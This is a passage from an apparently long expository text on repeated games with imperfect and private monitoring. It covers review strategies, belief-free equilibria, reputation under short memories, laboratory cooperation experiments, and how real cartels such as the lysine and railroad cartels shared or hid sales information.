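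With separate records, players can often still cooperate to some extent when they act very frequently. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, show that two firms cannot cooperate this way if they see only a market price that depends on their total output and moves continuously with random demand. As the time between output decisions shrinks to zero, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to the one-period equilibrium profit.

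Suppose a firm gains 1 per month by overproducing, and collusion adds 1 per month to each firm's profit. Overproducing for a month lowers the average price by one standard deviation of its random variation. The largest possible penalty is losing the benefits of collusion forever, which costs a firm at most 50 at an interest rate of 2 per cent a month. The firms start a price war when the average price for a period falls below a cutoff, which they set just high enough to deter overproduction in that period.

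| Firms can change output every | Chance of a false alarm per period | Average loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| **Month** | 0.12% | 0.06 |
| **Quarter of a month** | 0.14% | 0.28 |
| **Day** | 0.08% | 1.2 |
| **Hour** | 0.02% | 6.6 |

With daily decisions, overproduction lowers the average price by only 0.18 standard deviations, so a low price is weak evidence of it. A firm also gains little by overproducing for a single day, but the gain is not small enough to make up for the weak evidence. False alarms become so frequent over a month that they cost firms more than collusion is worth.

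The firms could try to avoid this by ignoring daily prices and judging only the monthly average. But after a few high prices, a price war would be unlikely and each firm would overproduce. After low prices, each would expect the other to help cut output to avoid a price war, which makes overproducing more tempting from the start.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that collusion still fails if the firms can sign binding contracts for payments that depend on the price. As with payments based on a group total, discouraging one firm from overproducing encourages the other to do so. The same problem arises if the firms take turns as the sole producer and a low price extends the current producer's turn. This deters the idle firm from producing secretly, but it gives the active firm a reason to overproduce and push the price down.

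Very long periods also make collusion difficult, since a firm can overproduce for longer before the other responds. Collusion is therefore most profitable when periods are of intermediate length. If the length stays fixed and the interest rate falls towards zero, the firms can get as close as they like to the full profits of collusion, because larger penalties allow lower cutoffs with fewer false alarms.

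Sannikov and Skrzypacz point to the cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid. Its members first tried to maintain a target price, but prices fell and they couldn't tell who was responsible. They then had their trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and a company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. This gave them separate records and slower reporting, so the conditions that make collusion impossible no longer applied.

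## Designing for players who hold different records

A trade association that publishes every member's sales gives a cartel shared evidence. Without such an association, a firm may know little beyond its own figures. Sellers and industrial buyers often negotiate prices in private, so a firm that loses sales can only suspect that a rival undercut it, and the rival doesn't know what the firm has noticed. With a public count, everyone knows when a punishment begins. Most of the strategies described so far depend on this shared knowledge, which players lose when their counts are private.

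To adapt the running example, suppose only player 1 sees the records of player 2's actions, and only player 2 sees the records of player 1's. The error rates stay the same, the errors are independent, and a player's payoffs give no information beyond the records that player sees.

### A failed count that the partner cannot see

Suppose each player counts the partner's bad records over a 20-period window and defects forever if the count reaches five. Both cooperate throughout the first window, but player 1 happens to count six bad records.

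If the count were public, both players would now expect mutual defection, and defecting would be the best reply. But player 2 doesn't know about the six bad records, and player 1, who believes player 2 has followed the agreement, must attribute them to chance. Player 2's count of player 1's actions stays below five in 95.7 per cent of windows, whatever player 1 has counted. So player 1 expects player 2 to keep cooperating, just as if player 1 had counted two bad records.

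The agreement requires player 1 to start defecting. At δ = 0.99 that is worth about 1.35, because player 2 will almost certainly notice in the next window and then defect forever. Ignoring the six bad records and carrying on with the agreement is worth about 1.71, so player 1 doesn't punish. Player 2 can anticipate this and defect throughout the first window.

*The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2021) points out that grim trigger has no counterpart under private monitoring, however precise the signals. A player who sees a bad signal in the first period still believes that the partner cooperated, so the partner can defect without being punished.

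A player has more reason to act on a bad record if the partner might have been defecting from the start. Tadashi Sekiguchi showed in 1997 that a kind of trigger strategy can come close to efficiency in the prisoner's dilemma if monitoring is nearly perfect, as Yamamoto (2012) recounts in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*. Each player has to track the probability that the other has already begun to defect.

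If the signals stay noisy while the players become more patient, permanent punishment fails. Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives an imperfect private signal of the other's action. He proved that when players are patient enough, every equilibrium in which nobody returns to cooperation after starting to defect gives payoffs close to the minimum, which is 1 in the running example. With public records, the tolerant grim trigger gave 1.75 whenever players were patient enough, so noise alone doesn't explain the low payoffs. More patient players are also more reluctant to start a permanent punishment, because they would give up a more valuable future.

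There are exceptions when the signals have a limited range. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) finds that two firms with private price signals can maintain the cartel's output with a slightly modified grim trigger if that range is not too wide.

### Announcing the counts

The most direct solution is to let the players talk. Compte (1998) and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, proved folk theorems for players who publicly report what they have observed. The reports don't directly affect payoffs, and nobody can verify them.

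Players can report at intervals. In the running example, they could stay silent for 20 periods and then announce their counts. Until then, player 2 doesn't know how many bad records player 1 has seen, and if errors are independent, player 2's own records contain no information about that number. Private monitoring therefore hides the running count without a third party, so neither player can slack off after a lucky start.

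Honest reports are difficult to get. If reporting a high count led to mutual defection, player 1 would suffer too and would prefer to report a low count. If it led player 2 to pay player 1, player 1 would always report a high count. The penalty for player 2 must therefore leave player 1's payoff unchanged.

The prisoner's dilemma allows such a penalty. Suppose player 2 cooperates alone for one period and then both players defect for one period. Player 1 gets 3 and then 1, the same total as from two periods of mutual cooperation. Player 2 gets 0 and then 1 instead of 2 and 2, a loss of 3. Repeating this two-period cycle for about 21 periods reduces player 2's total payoff by the 31.3 units that a cutoff of five requires. The penalty needs small adjustments for discounting, and later reports are needed to check that player 2 cooperates when it is supposed to. In a group of three or more, player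 2 could instead transfer payoff to someone who had no part in the report, and the penalty would then not reduce the group's total payoff.

Player 1 now does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, says that players in the 1998 equilibria strictly prefer the agreed actions but are always indifferent between true and false reports.

The early theorems needed more from the signals than individual full rank. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, explains that rewarding honesty is hard because no player has precise evidence that another has lied. His own version with talk makes do with three assumptions:

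- For each player, at least one other player's signals satisfy individual full rank, so somebody can detect that player's deviations.
- Every player can receive every signal, whatever the players do.
- The payoffs that improve on a stage-game equilibrium for everyone form a set with as many dimensions as there are players.

Sufficiently patient players can then sustain any payoffs inside that set. If two players send messages that are very unlikely to both be true, nobody can tell which of them is lying, so both return to the stage-game equilibrium for a long time. The theorem covers only payoffs above that equilibrium because it relies on this threat.

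Sugaya's assumptions also allow public signals. He concludes that the inefficiency in the partnership game of Radner, Myerson and Maskin comes from considering only strategies that depend on the public record. Partners who also use their private knowledge of their own past efforts can sometimes do better.

### Reviews that make both actions equally good

Players who can't talk need another reason to carry out a punishment that the partner doesn't expect. One solution is to make each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever the partner has seen. The player is then willing to punish after a high count and cooperate after a low one. An equilibrium with this property is called belief-free, because a player never has to guess what is in the partner's records.

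Judging every record separately doesn't work in the running example. Suppose each player either rewards the partner by cooperating or punishes by defecting, and switches between the two at random with probabilities that depend on the latest record. To make cooperation as good as defection, a bad record during a reward must again lower the partner's payoff by 2.5 units, which leaves a partner who cooperates with 1.75, as before. During a punishment, a good record must raise the partner's payoff by 2.5 units. But a partner who defects still gets good records half the time and so averages 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25, which makes the punishment better than the reward.

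The first belief-free equilibria therefore required nearly perfect monitoring. In 2004, Hitoshi Matsushima removed that requirement for two players by combining such equilibria with reviews like Radner's. Each player chooses one action for the whole window, then uses the partner's count to decide whether to reward or punish the partner in the next window.

A 20-period review with a cutoff of four works at δ = 0.99. A rewarding player who counts four or more bad records switches to punishing with probability 0.30, and a punishing player who counts three or fewer switches back to rewarding with the same probability. If we ignore discounting within the window, each switch is worth enough to give the test a value of 23.1 units. The table shows the partner's payoff over the window, including the expected effect of the test.

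| | Partner cooperates throughout | Partner defects throughout |
|---|---|---|
| **While being rewarded** | 40 − 0.133 × 23.1 = 36.9 | 60 − 0.999 × 23.1 = 36.9 |
| **While being punished** | 0 + 0.867 × 23.1 = 20.0 | 20 + 0.001 × 23.1 = 20.0 |

Each row has equal entries, so the partner is willing to do either. The average is about 1.85 per period during a reward and 1.00 during a punishment, so the reward is now better than the punishment, as it should be. Mixing the two actions within a window gives less. A single defection gains 1 but adds about 1.7 to the expected penalty. A 100-period review with a cutoff of 16 raises the rewarded player's average to about 1.96 for players patient enough to use it, and longer reviews bring it closer to 2.

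Independent errors are essential here. In an example of Sugaya's, a player's daily signal is good with probability 0.6 if the partner cooperates and 0.3 if the partner defects. A year of cooperation should therefore produce about 219 good days, and a year of defection about 110. The player can't require many more than 219, or honest partners would fail too often. If the two players' signals are correlated, a partner who has had an unusually good year can infer that the player has too. The partner then expects to pass anyway and starts to defect.

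Matsushima's folk theorem covers only the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Yamamoto extends the method to any number of players. He assumes that players' signals are independent given their actions, that every signal is always possible, and that each player's signals can distinguish every combination of the others' actions. Under these conditions, a full folk theorem holds for the prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. It also holds when the signals are slightly correlated.

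In other games, such reviews may support only some of the payoffs that a folk theorem would. Every action a player might take in a window has to be optimal, even the one with the lowest payoff, so the player's total can't exceed what they would get by choosing the lowest-paying one in every window. Yamamoto finds that the method still often allows nearly efficient collusion when firms can cut prices secretly.

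Indifference also makes these equilibria fragile. Heller considers a large population in which everyone plays a belief-free strategy and a few start to defect whenever defecting is one of the optimal actions. These defectors do as well as the others against the original players and better against one another, so their numbers grow. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who always defect can then take over, and no small group can displace them. Heller indicates that the argument extends to belief-free reviews.

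The equilibria with announcements pass a milder version of this test, because their players are indifferent only about what to report. Heller knew of no equilibrium that was stable in this sense and sustained cooperation without communication when signals are independent. If none exists, this kind of collusion would require communication, which would matter for antitrust law.

### Sending messages through actions

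Players who can't talk can still communicate through their actions. In the running example, player 1 could cooperate for 40 periods to send one message and defect for 40 periods to send another. If player 2 treats ten or more bad records as the second message, she misreads cooperation about once in 200 times and defection about once in 3,000.

Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski used messages like these in 2006 to prove a folk theorem for general games with nearly perfect private monitoring. They divide the game into phases of several periods. At the start of each phase, a player's best plan doesn't depend on what the others have seen. Within a phase, the players coordinate, and what they should do depends on earlier signals. Because monitoring is nearly perfect, each player can be almost sure of what the others observed.

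An obvious remedy for noisier signals is to replace each period of such a phase with a long review round, but this makes a player's best action very complicated to calculate. During the round, the player gradually learns what the partner is doing. This changes the player's beliefs about what the partner saw earlier, and so about which action is best now.

Sugaya simplifies them by having players announce their next action at the end of each round. If a player's announcement is wrong given what the partner has seen, the partner adjusts their strategy so that the player still does best by acting as announced. The partner also punishes the error, which gives the player a reason to work out the right announcement.

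The last step is to replace the announcements with actions. Spoken messages are public, but a player who sends a message through actions can't be sure how the partner has read it. In larger groups, two players may also disagree about what a third player's message was. Yamamoto's construction handles this by adding stages in which the players compare their readings.

Sugaya (2011, published in final form in 2022) used this approach to prove a folk theorem for almost every private monitoring structure in which each player has enough different signals. The players need neither talk nor a public lottery, and their signals may be correlated. Private records are therefore no obstacle for players who are patient enough, but the method is slow. In the running example at δ = 0.99, the best review windows last 30 or 40 periods, so a single yes-or-no message would take as long as a review.

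### A seller whose buyers see only recent counts

In many markets, only one side stays long enough to carry out a plan. An eBay seller meets a stream of buyers, most of whom will never return. Each buyer can see how many good and bad reviews the seller has received lately, but can't easily see their order. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2024) models this by letting each buyer see only how often the seller took each action in the last K periods.

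In each period, a buyer orders goods. The seller either customises them for the buyer or supplies standard ones, while the buyer decides whether to keep the whole order or return part of it. The payoffs below, with the seller's listed first, are one example that meets Pei's conditions.

| | Buyer keeps the order | Buyer returns part |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller customises** | 0.7, 1 | −0.3, 0.7 |
| **Seller supplies standard goods** | 1, −0.7 | 0.4, 0 |

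Customising costs the seller 0.3 if the buyer keeps the order and 0.7 if the buyer returns part of it, because customised goods are harder to resell. The buyer does best to keep the order if the chance that the goods are customised is at least 0.7. In a single period, the seller would supply standard goods and the buyer would return some of them.

Buyers believe that the seller may be honest, in which case the seller customises every time, regardless of profit. Otherwise the seller is strategic and maximises their discounted payoff. A seller who could commit to customising would get 0.7 per period. Pei proves that a patient strategic seller gets at least about that much in every equilibrium, for any K of at least 1. Earlier results of this kind relied on buyers having long or unlimited memories.

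The proof rests on showing that a seller with a clean record never lapses and later rebuilds it. Suppose K = 4 and a strategic seller with four customised orders lapses by supplying standard goods, but later restores the record. Just before the record is clean again, the seller's last four actions are a lapse followed by three customised orders. Customising now would make the record clean, while another lapse would leave three customised orders followed by a lapse. The seller could choose between the same two resulting records when its record was clean, yet it chose to lapse then and chooses to customise now.

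Only the current payoff can explain the difference. Customising costs the seller less when buyers keep their orders, so buyers must be at least as trusting after one lapse as after none. But buyers can't see the order of the actions, so they treat every record with one lapse alike. The seller could therefore lapse once every four periods, so that its record always shows exactly one lapse, and face buyers who are no less trusting than those who see a clean record. Pei shows that the seller would gain either by doing this or by lapsing again at once, so rebuilding the record can't be optimal.

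A strategic seller therefore abandons a clean record at most once. A buyer who sees a clean record doesn't know how long the seller has been in business, so has little reason to think that today is the day. If π₀ is the chance that the seller is honest, the buyer's estimate of the chance of a lapse is at most

(1 − δ)(1 − π₀)/π₀.

With one honest seller in 20 and δ = 0.99, this is 0.19, so the buyer expects customised goods with probability at least 0.81 and keeps the order. A seller who always customises risks returns only during the first K periods, while the record is filling up, and so gets at least δ^K − 0.3, which is about 0.66 for K = 4.

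Hiding the order of actions helps here, although it concealed the cheating in the irrigation example. Pei shows that if buyers saw the exact sequence and K were large enough, the game would also have equilibria in which both the seller and the buyers do distinctly worse. Buyers might then distrust a clean record because they expected the seller to exploit it and rebuild it.

### Why a longer window can weaken the punishment

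The guarantee concerns the seller's payoff. The seller may have a strategy with an even higher payoff than customising every time, and whether buyers are well served depends on K.

A longer window exposes each lapse to more buyers, which should discourage lapses, but it also makes those buyers less willing to punish. Suppose buyers expect a strategic seller to lapse once every K periods. A buyer who sees one lapse in the last K actions knows that the seller isn't honest, but the chance of a lapse today is only about 1/K. With K = 3, the chance of customised goods is about 0.67, so the buyer returns part of the order and regular lapses are unprofitable. With K = 4, the chance is 0.75, so the buyer keeps the order. The seller can then lapse every fourth period, as buyers expect, without being punished.

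The table shows the most lapses that buyers will accept in an equilibrium of this kind, with the average payoffs of a strategic seller and the buyers they meet:

| Window K | Lapses per window | Seller's average | Buyers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **4** | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| **5** | 1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| **7** | 2 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

Buyers keep their orders when the chance of customised goods is above x. Pei's cutoff is 1/(1 − x) rounded up to a whole number, which is 4 here. Below the cutoff, a patient seller customises in almost every period and buyers get nearly their best payoff in every equilibrium. At or above it, some equilibria leave buyers clearly worse off. Buyers don't always do worse when K rises, because lapses come in whole numbers, as the rows for 4 and 5 show.

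The result on short windows depends on the possibility of honest sellers. Without that possibility, buyers could expect standard goods every time, for any K, and the seller would have no reason to supply anything else. Pei extends the theorems to counts that contain a few errors. With errors as common as in the running example, a short window would also bring back false alarms.

The seller must also be unable to tamper with the count. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, lets an opportunistic seller erase actions from the record at a low cost, while honest sellers never do. The opportunistic seller still has a reason to build a good record and can earn more than the commitment payoff once the record is long enough. But if the seller expects to stay in business long enough, their payoff over the whole game falls close to the minimum that buyers can force on them.

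### Samples of a stranger's past actions

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies cooperation between strangers. Members of a large population meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each sees a small sample of k actions that the partner took against other people. A few members follow fixed strategies, so a partner whose sample contains more defections is more likely to defect again.

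If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, cooperation can't last. People would have the strongest reason to defect against partners with good samples, so a bad reputation would bring no disadvantage. If defecting gains more against a defector, cooperation is possible with samples of two or more. Everybody cooperates after seeing no defections, some defect after seeing one, and everybody defects after seeing at least two.

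Cooperation lasts only if the right share of people punish a single defection. If nobody did, people could defect occasionally without being punished, since two defections would hardly ever appear in the same sample. If everyone did, each defection would on average appear in k later samples and provoke k more, so defection would spread. In one example, defecting gains 1 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, each sample contains two actions, and the few committed members choose at random. One person in six then punishes a single defection.

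Heller and Mohlin also consider samples that show only whether a past meeting involved any defection, like a group total for two players. Cooperation then requires the gain from defecting on a cooperator to be less than half the cooperator's loss.

The running example lies exactly on both boundaries. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, and reduces a cooperating partner's payoff by 2. When samples show the partner's own actions, Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation can still be an equilibrium in this borderline case, but permanent defection is the only evolutionarily stable outcome.

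## What experiments and cartels show

Economists test theories of repeated games in the laboratory by paying volunteers to play a prisoner's dilemma that continues after each round with a fixed probability. That probability serves as the discount factor, so a game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average. When a game ends, the players get new partners and start another.

### Reacting to the latest signal

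Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, ran such games with 240 students and δ = 0.9. Each player earned 25 points a round if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player earned 15. After each round, both players saw the same number instead of each other's actions. This number averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had. Three of the treatments added random noise to it, with standard deviations of about 1.4, 5.7 and 14.

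The table puts payoffs on a scale from 0 for constant mutual defection to 1 for constant mutual cooperation. The middle column gives the highest payoff players can get in a symmetric equilibrium based on the public signal.

| Treatment | Highest equilibrium payoff | Average payoff achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **No noise** | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| **Low noise** | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| **Medium noise** | 0.49 | 0.70 |
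| **High noise** | 0 | 0.47 |
| **No signal at all** | 0 | 0.27 |
| **New partner every round** | 0 | 0.42 |

Payoffs fell as noise rose, but much less steeply than the theory predicts. Players with clear signals did worse than they could have, and players with poor signals did better than any such equilibrium allows. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that accidental choices could explain both results, because they hurt players who plan to cooperate and help players who plan to defect. As players gained experience, their behaviour moved closer to the theory. Over the session, cooperation rose where an equilibrium could support it and fell where none could.

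In most treatments, the rule that best described players' behavior was to cooperate if the latest signal was above some threshold and otherwise defect. Signals from two rounds earlier had no significant effect except in the treatment without noise, and rules with longer memories fit no better.

Pooling signals into a count might not have helped the students, because both players saw every signal as it arrived and would have known when they could safely defect. The best equilibrium in the table, like the students' play, starts punishment after one signal. With low noise, Aoyagi and Fréchette's formulas put the trigger at a signal below about 15.6, which cooperating players would see about once in 160 rounds. But that punishment lasts forever, whereas the students went back to cooperating after the next high signal.

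### Waiting for a second defection

Players used strategies with longer memories when they saw each other's actions but couldn't tell whether they were deliberate. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) recruited 384 people at Harvard to play games with δ = 7/8. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each intended action with probability 1/8. Cooperating cost a player c and gave the partner b. Players cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds when b/c was 1.5, a ratio at which no equilibrium supports cooperation, and in 49 to 61 per cent when it was 2, 2.5 or 4.

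The possibility of error made people more patient with their partners. At the highest ratio, players who had been cooperating continued after a partner's first defection in 66 per cent of cases at the higher error rate, 77 per cent when errors were half as common, and 42 per cent when there were none. Many told the experimenters that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, which succeeded.

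Fudenberg and colleagues listed candidate strategies and estimated which mixture of them best explained the players' choices. Strategies that depend on at most the previous round made up 76 per cent of play in games without errors but only 33 per cent in games with errors. One common strategy was "tit for two tats", which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row.

In review terms, a tit-for-two-tats player checks an overlapping window of two rounds and tolerates one defection. Someone who always means to cooperate will defect by accident in both of two given rounds only once in 64 times, compared with once in eight for a single round. Other players can also exploit this tolerance. In simulations by Fudenberg and colleagues, a player who alternated between defecting and cooperating did better against tit for two tats than another tit-for-two-tats player did.

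A harsher related strategy defects forever after two consecutive rounds in which at least one player defected. If players never made errors, a player could defect once without punishment. But when errors are possible, an accidental defection by either player in the round after a deliberate one would trigger permanent punishment, and at b/c = 4 that risk is enough to make the strategy an equilibrium.

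Fudenberg and colleagues also checked for players who cooperate until the partner's share of defections passes a threshold. They found no significant use of this strategy, which was the closest on their list to Rubinstein's test for repeated offences. Their subjects waited for short runs of defections before punishing, rather than tracking the long-run share.

### When the partner can't see the count

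The case for pooling is stronger under private monitoring, because the partner cannot see a player's count of bad signals. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three versions of one game, with 206 subjects and δ = 0.9. Depending on the version, players saw actions exactly, saw public signals that were wrong 10 per cent of the time, or saw only a private signal of the partner's action with the same error rate.

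| | Exact actions | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in the last four games** | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| **Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal** | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| **Estimated share using a running count** | 0% | 11% | 20% |

Players still cooperated when signals were private, although equilibria that support cooperation are much harder to construct in that case. The last row refers to the strategy Sum2, which is the clearest sign of pooling in any of these experiments. A Sum2 player keeps a score that starts at 0, rises by one after a good signal and falls by one after a bad one, but always stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates unless the score is negative. Sum2 was the second most common strategy under private monitoring, after constant defection.

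Like CUSUM, Sum2 stops a long good record from building up unlimited credit. In a long game, it would punish an honest partner in about one round in 740, while a player who defects after every bad signal would do so in one round in ten. But Sum2 is too tolerant to deter occasional cheating. A partner who defected at random in a tenth of all rounds would gain 0.8 points per round and lose about 0.3 through extra punishment.

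In *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016) gave players more time to count. Their games lasted 30 rounds on average, and the 108 subjects in Tokyo could review the history on screen. Each subject played two treatments, one in which private signals were correct with probability 0.9 and one in which they were correct with probability 0.6.

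Subjects pooled signals from several rounds less when the signals were wrong 40 per cent of the time than when they were accurate, although players have most to gain from pooling when a single signal is unreliable. Lenient strategies, which wait for repeated bad signals before punishing, had an estimated share of 21 per cent with accurate signals and 4 per cent with poor ones, and the smaller figure was not significantly different from zero. Signals from two rounds earlier had little effect in either treatment. Overall cooperation fell from 67 to 36 per cent as the signals got worse.

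Most subjects seemed to follow some form of "generous tit for tat", cooperating with a higher probability after a good signal than after a bad one. For this to be an equilibrium in the Tokyo game, the gap between the two probabilities must be 0.235 with accurate signals and 0.94 with poor ones, because players must respond more strongly to a less accurate signal to deter defection. The actual gaps were 0.51 and 0.17. Subjects therefore punished more than necessary when signals were accurate, and so little when signals were poor that defecting earned more than cooperating.

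Counting bad signals would have been difficult even for a player who understood its value. Over 30 rounds with poor signals, a cooperating partner produces 12 bad signals on average and a constant defector produces 18. A cutoff of 15 would wrongly flag 18 per cent of cooperators and miss 10 per cent of constant defectors. An average game would also be over before the 30 rounds were complete.

Kayaba and colleagues also question how other experimenters interpret leniency. A player who ignores half of all bad signals at random can look much like one who waits for a second bad signal. Kayaba and colleagues included many more random strategies among their candidates, and these accounted for most of the behaviour. Fudenberg and colleagues had added a few random strategies to their own analysis and still attributed most leniency to longer memories. The two findings could both be right, because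 Fudenberg and colleagues used public signals and Kayaba and colleagues used private ones.

### When one signal proves a defection

Better evidence doesn't necessarily produce more cooperation. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) compared two kinds of public signal in an experiment with 144 students in Konstanz and δ = 0.8. Each signal was wrong with probability 0.2. In one treatment the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals were always identical if the players had chosen the same action and independent if they had not. Different signals therefore proved that exactly one player had defected, and the player who had cooperated knew it was the other.

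A lone defection produced different signals with probability 0.68, while mutual cooperation never did. Players could therefore use a grim trigger without risking a false alarm. The trigger works if δ is at least 0.54. With independent signals, cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.81, just above the value in the experiment.

More than half of the students in the correlated treatment used strategies that responded to mismatched signals. Even so, they cooperated about as often as students in the independent treatment, 78 per cent of the time compared with 79 per cent. When players had cooperated and then saw a good signal about themselves and a bad one about their partner, they kept cooperating 79 per cent of the time if errors were independent, but only 33 per cent of the time if the mismatch proved that the partner had defected. In each treatment, some students defected, and partners who were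 certain of a defection punished it when they would have held back if in doubt.

All the students could chat for two minutes before each game, and most pairs proposed mutual cooperation. That may explain why cooperation was so common with independent signals, where Bao and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the students cooperated whatever they saw.

### How much counting the games allowed

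Most of these games were too short for a long review. Even an error-free count can deter constant defection over a window of L rounds only if δ^L is at least the discount factor that grim trigger needs with perfect monitoring. For each design, that gives the longest window that could possibly have worked:

| Experiment | Average length of a game | Longest possible window | How players used the signals |
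|---|---|---|---|
| **Aoyagi and Fréchette** | 10 | 13 | Mostly the latest one |
| **Fudenberg and colleagues, b/c = 4** | 8 | 10 | Two or three bad rounds in a row |
| **Aoyagi and colleagues** | 10 | 12 | Short runs, and some running counts |
| **Kayaba and colleagues** | 30 | 50 | Mostly the latest one |
| **Bao and colleagues** | 5 | 3 | The latest pair |

Noise shortens the useful window further. In the running example at δ = 0.99, the best windows were about half the maximum length. The same ratio would give five or six rounds in the first three experiments, and waiting for two or three bad signals is close to that. Only the Tokyo games left room for a count of 20 or more, and the players there didn't use one.

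None of the lists of candidate strategies included Radner's kind of review. The statistical method can detect only listed strategies, so these estimates are weaker evidence against reviews than against long memories in general.

One experiment, *A laboratory study of voluntary public goods provision with imperfect monitoring* (Cason and Khan, 1999), did impose a window. In 17 sessions, Cason and Khan asked groups to contribute to a shared project. In the delayed treatment, members learned what the others had contributed only every six periods. Reporting more often did not raise contributions unless members could talk face to face. Talking raised contributions greatly, even with delayed reports.

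Because the reports were accurate, this experiment measures the harm from delay but not the benefit of pooling noisy evidence. Its games also had a fixed end, and Aoyagi and Fréchette point out that the paper doesn't specify what participants knew about the length. The threat of future punishment may therefore have been weak to begin with.

*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012), another study of contributions to a shared project, shows the harm of punishing on bad evidence more clearly. When group members saw each other's contributions accurately, harsher punishments steadily raised their average payoff after costs. When monitoring was noisy, groups with an ordinary punishment option ended up worse off than groups with none, and groups with a severe option did about as well as groups with none.

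### Reading a trigger from price wars

Outside the laboratory, economists can see firms' prices but rarely their strategies. Their main test case for the Green–Porter model is the Joint Executive Committee, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s. Aoyagi and Fréchette recount how the findings changed. In 1983, Robert Porter estimated when the railroads were colluding and when they were in a price war. He treated each period as a separate random draw, which doesn't fit a war of fixed length, because behaviour in a given week then depends on when the war began. Later work allowed one period's behaviour to affect the next.

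Glenn Ellison reanalysed the same data in 1994 and found that the railroads came close to monopoly behaviour while they colluded, whereas earlier estimates had put them nearer to Cournot competition. He also identified several factors that made a price war significantly more likely. But the trigger he estimated was too weak to deter cheating, and he found signs of secret price cuts, which never happen in the Green–Porter equilibrium.

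The price wars are consistent with a trigger strategy but do not show which one the railroads used. Economists have to infer what the railroads watched and how they responded to it. They could have watched prices, market shares, total shipments or some combination. A war that follows a bad week might be a reaction to that week alone or to the number of bad weeks over a longer period, so the window and the tolerance remain unknown.

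### Buying back the excess

Some later cartels left a clearer record of what they counted. Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins. Aoyagi and colleagues report that members of these cartels went to great lengths to share their sales figures. The citric acid and lysine cartels compared sales with agreed shares over months or a year. Firms that had sold too much then bought from firms that had sold too little, as already described for lysine.

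Suppose two firms agree to split a market 60 to 40 and together sell 1,000 tonnes in a year. If the first sells 630 tonnes, it could settle by buying 30 tonnes from the second, which moves profit to the second firm without a price war. The firms don't need a sharp cutoff because the purchase grows with the excess, so a firm that oversold by chance buys less than one that cheated heavily. The accounting period is still a window, but the firms can manage without a tolerance if they settle every difference.

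In Harrington and Skrzypacz's theory, firms need such transfers to sustain collusion when their prices are private. The practice fits the theory, but we can't tell from the settlement records what would have happened if a firm had refused to buy. If the threat worked, no firm refused and none was punished. The known cases are also limited to cartels that authorities caught, which may differ from those that escaped.

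### Cartels that preferred to know less

Other cartels kept their members from seeing each other's sales. In the isostatic graphite cartel, members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so everyone saw only the total. Members of cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates. All of these cartels were plainly illegal, so a wish to obey the law doesn't explain the secrecy.

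A group total is poor evidence of who cheated, as the partnership games showed. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain why firms might share only a total anyway. More information helps a cartel detect cheating and adjust its prices to market conditions, but it also helps a member choose the best moment to cheat. This last effect can outweigh the other two when firms divide the market by territory. In the choline chloride cartel, for example, European producers agreed to leave North America and North American producers agreed to leave Europe. A firm in such a cartel doesn't need sales reports to notice a rival entering its home market, or information about demand abroad to set its price at home.

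For example, suppose a firm earns 6 per period in its home market. By undercutting a rival abroad, it could earn 10 once when demand there is high or 2 when it is low, and the two are equally likely. Entering would end the agreement and cost the firm its home profit from then on. If it knows nothing about current demand abroad, it expects to gain 6 and stays out if

6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6,

or δ ≥ 1/2. If sales reports reveal when demand is high, it can wait for a gain of 10, and the agreement needs δ ≥ 0.625. The reports make the cartel less stable although they contain nothing false.

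This reverses the usual result for public signals, where firms can always agree to disregard extra detail. A firm can't commit to ignoring private information. In examples with all three effects, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that more patient cartels should share more, while cartels facing more persistent demand should share less, because past sales are then a better guide to where cheating would be profitable today.

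They offer the real cartels as suggestive evidence. Several cartels both divided their markets and used coarse reports, but the statistical link between the two practices is weak. The use of totals also doesn't show whether a cartel relied on them to detect cheating, or how it would have responded to a suspicious total.

In *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner describe a bidding ring that chose the winner of each auction in advance and, when it feared defection, hid the winner's bid from the other members. A member who wanted to steal the contract then didn't know what price to undercut. The secrecy works best if the winner also randomises the bid, and they estimate from the ring's own bids that this could raise profits by about 56 per cent.

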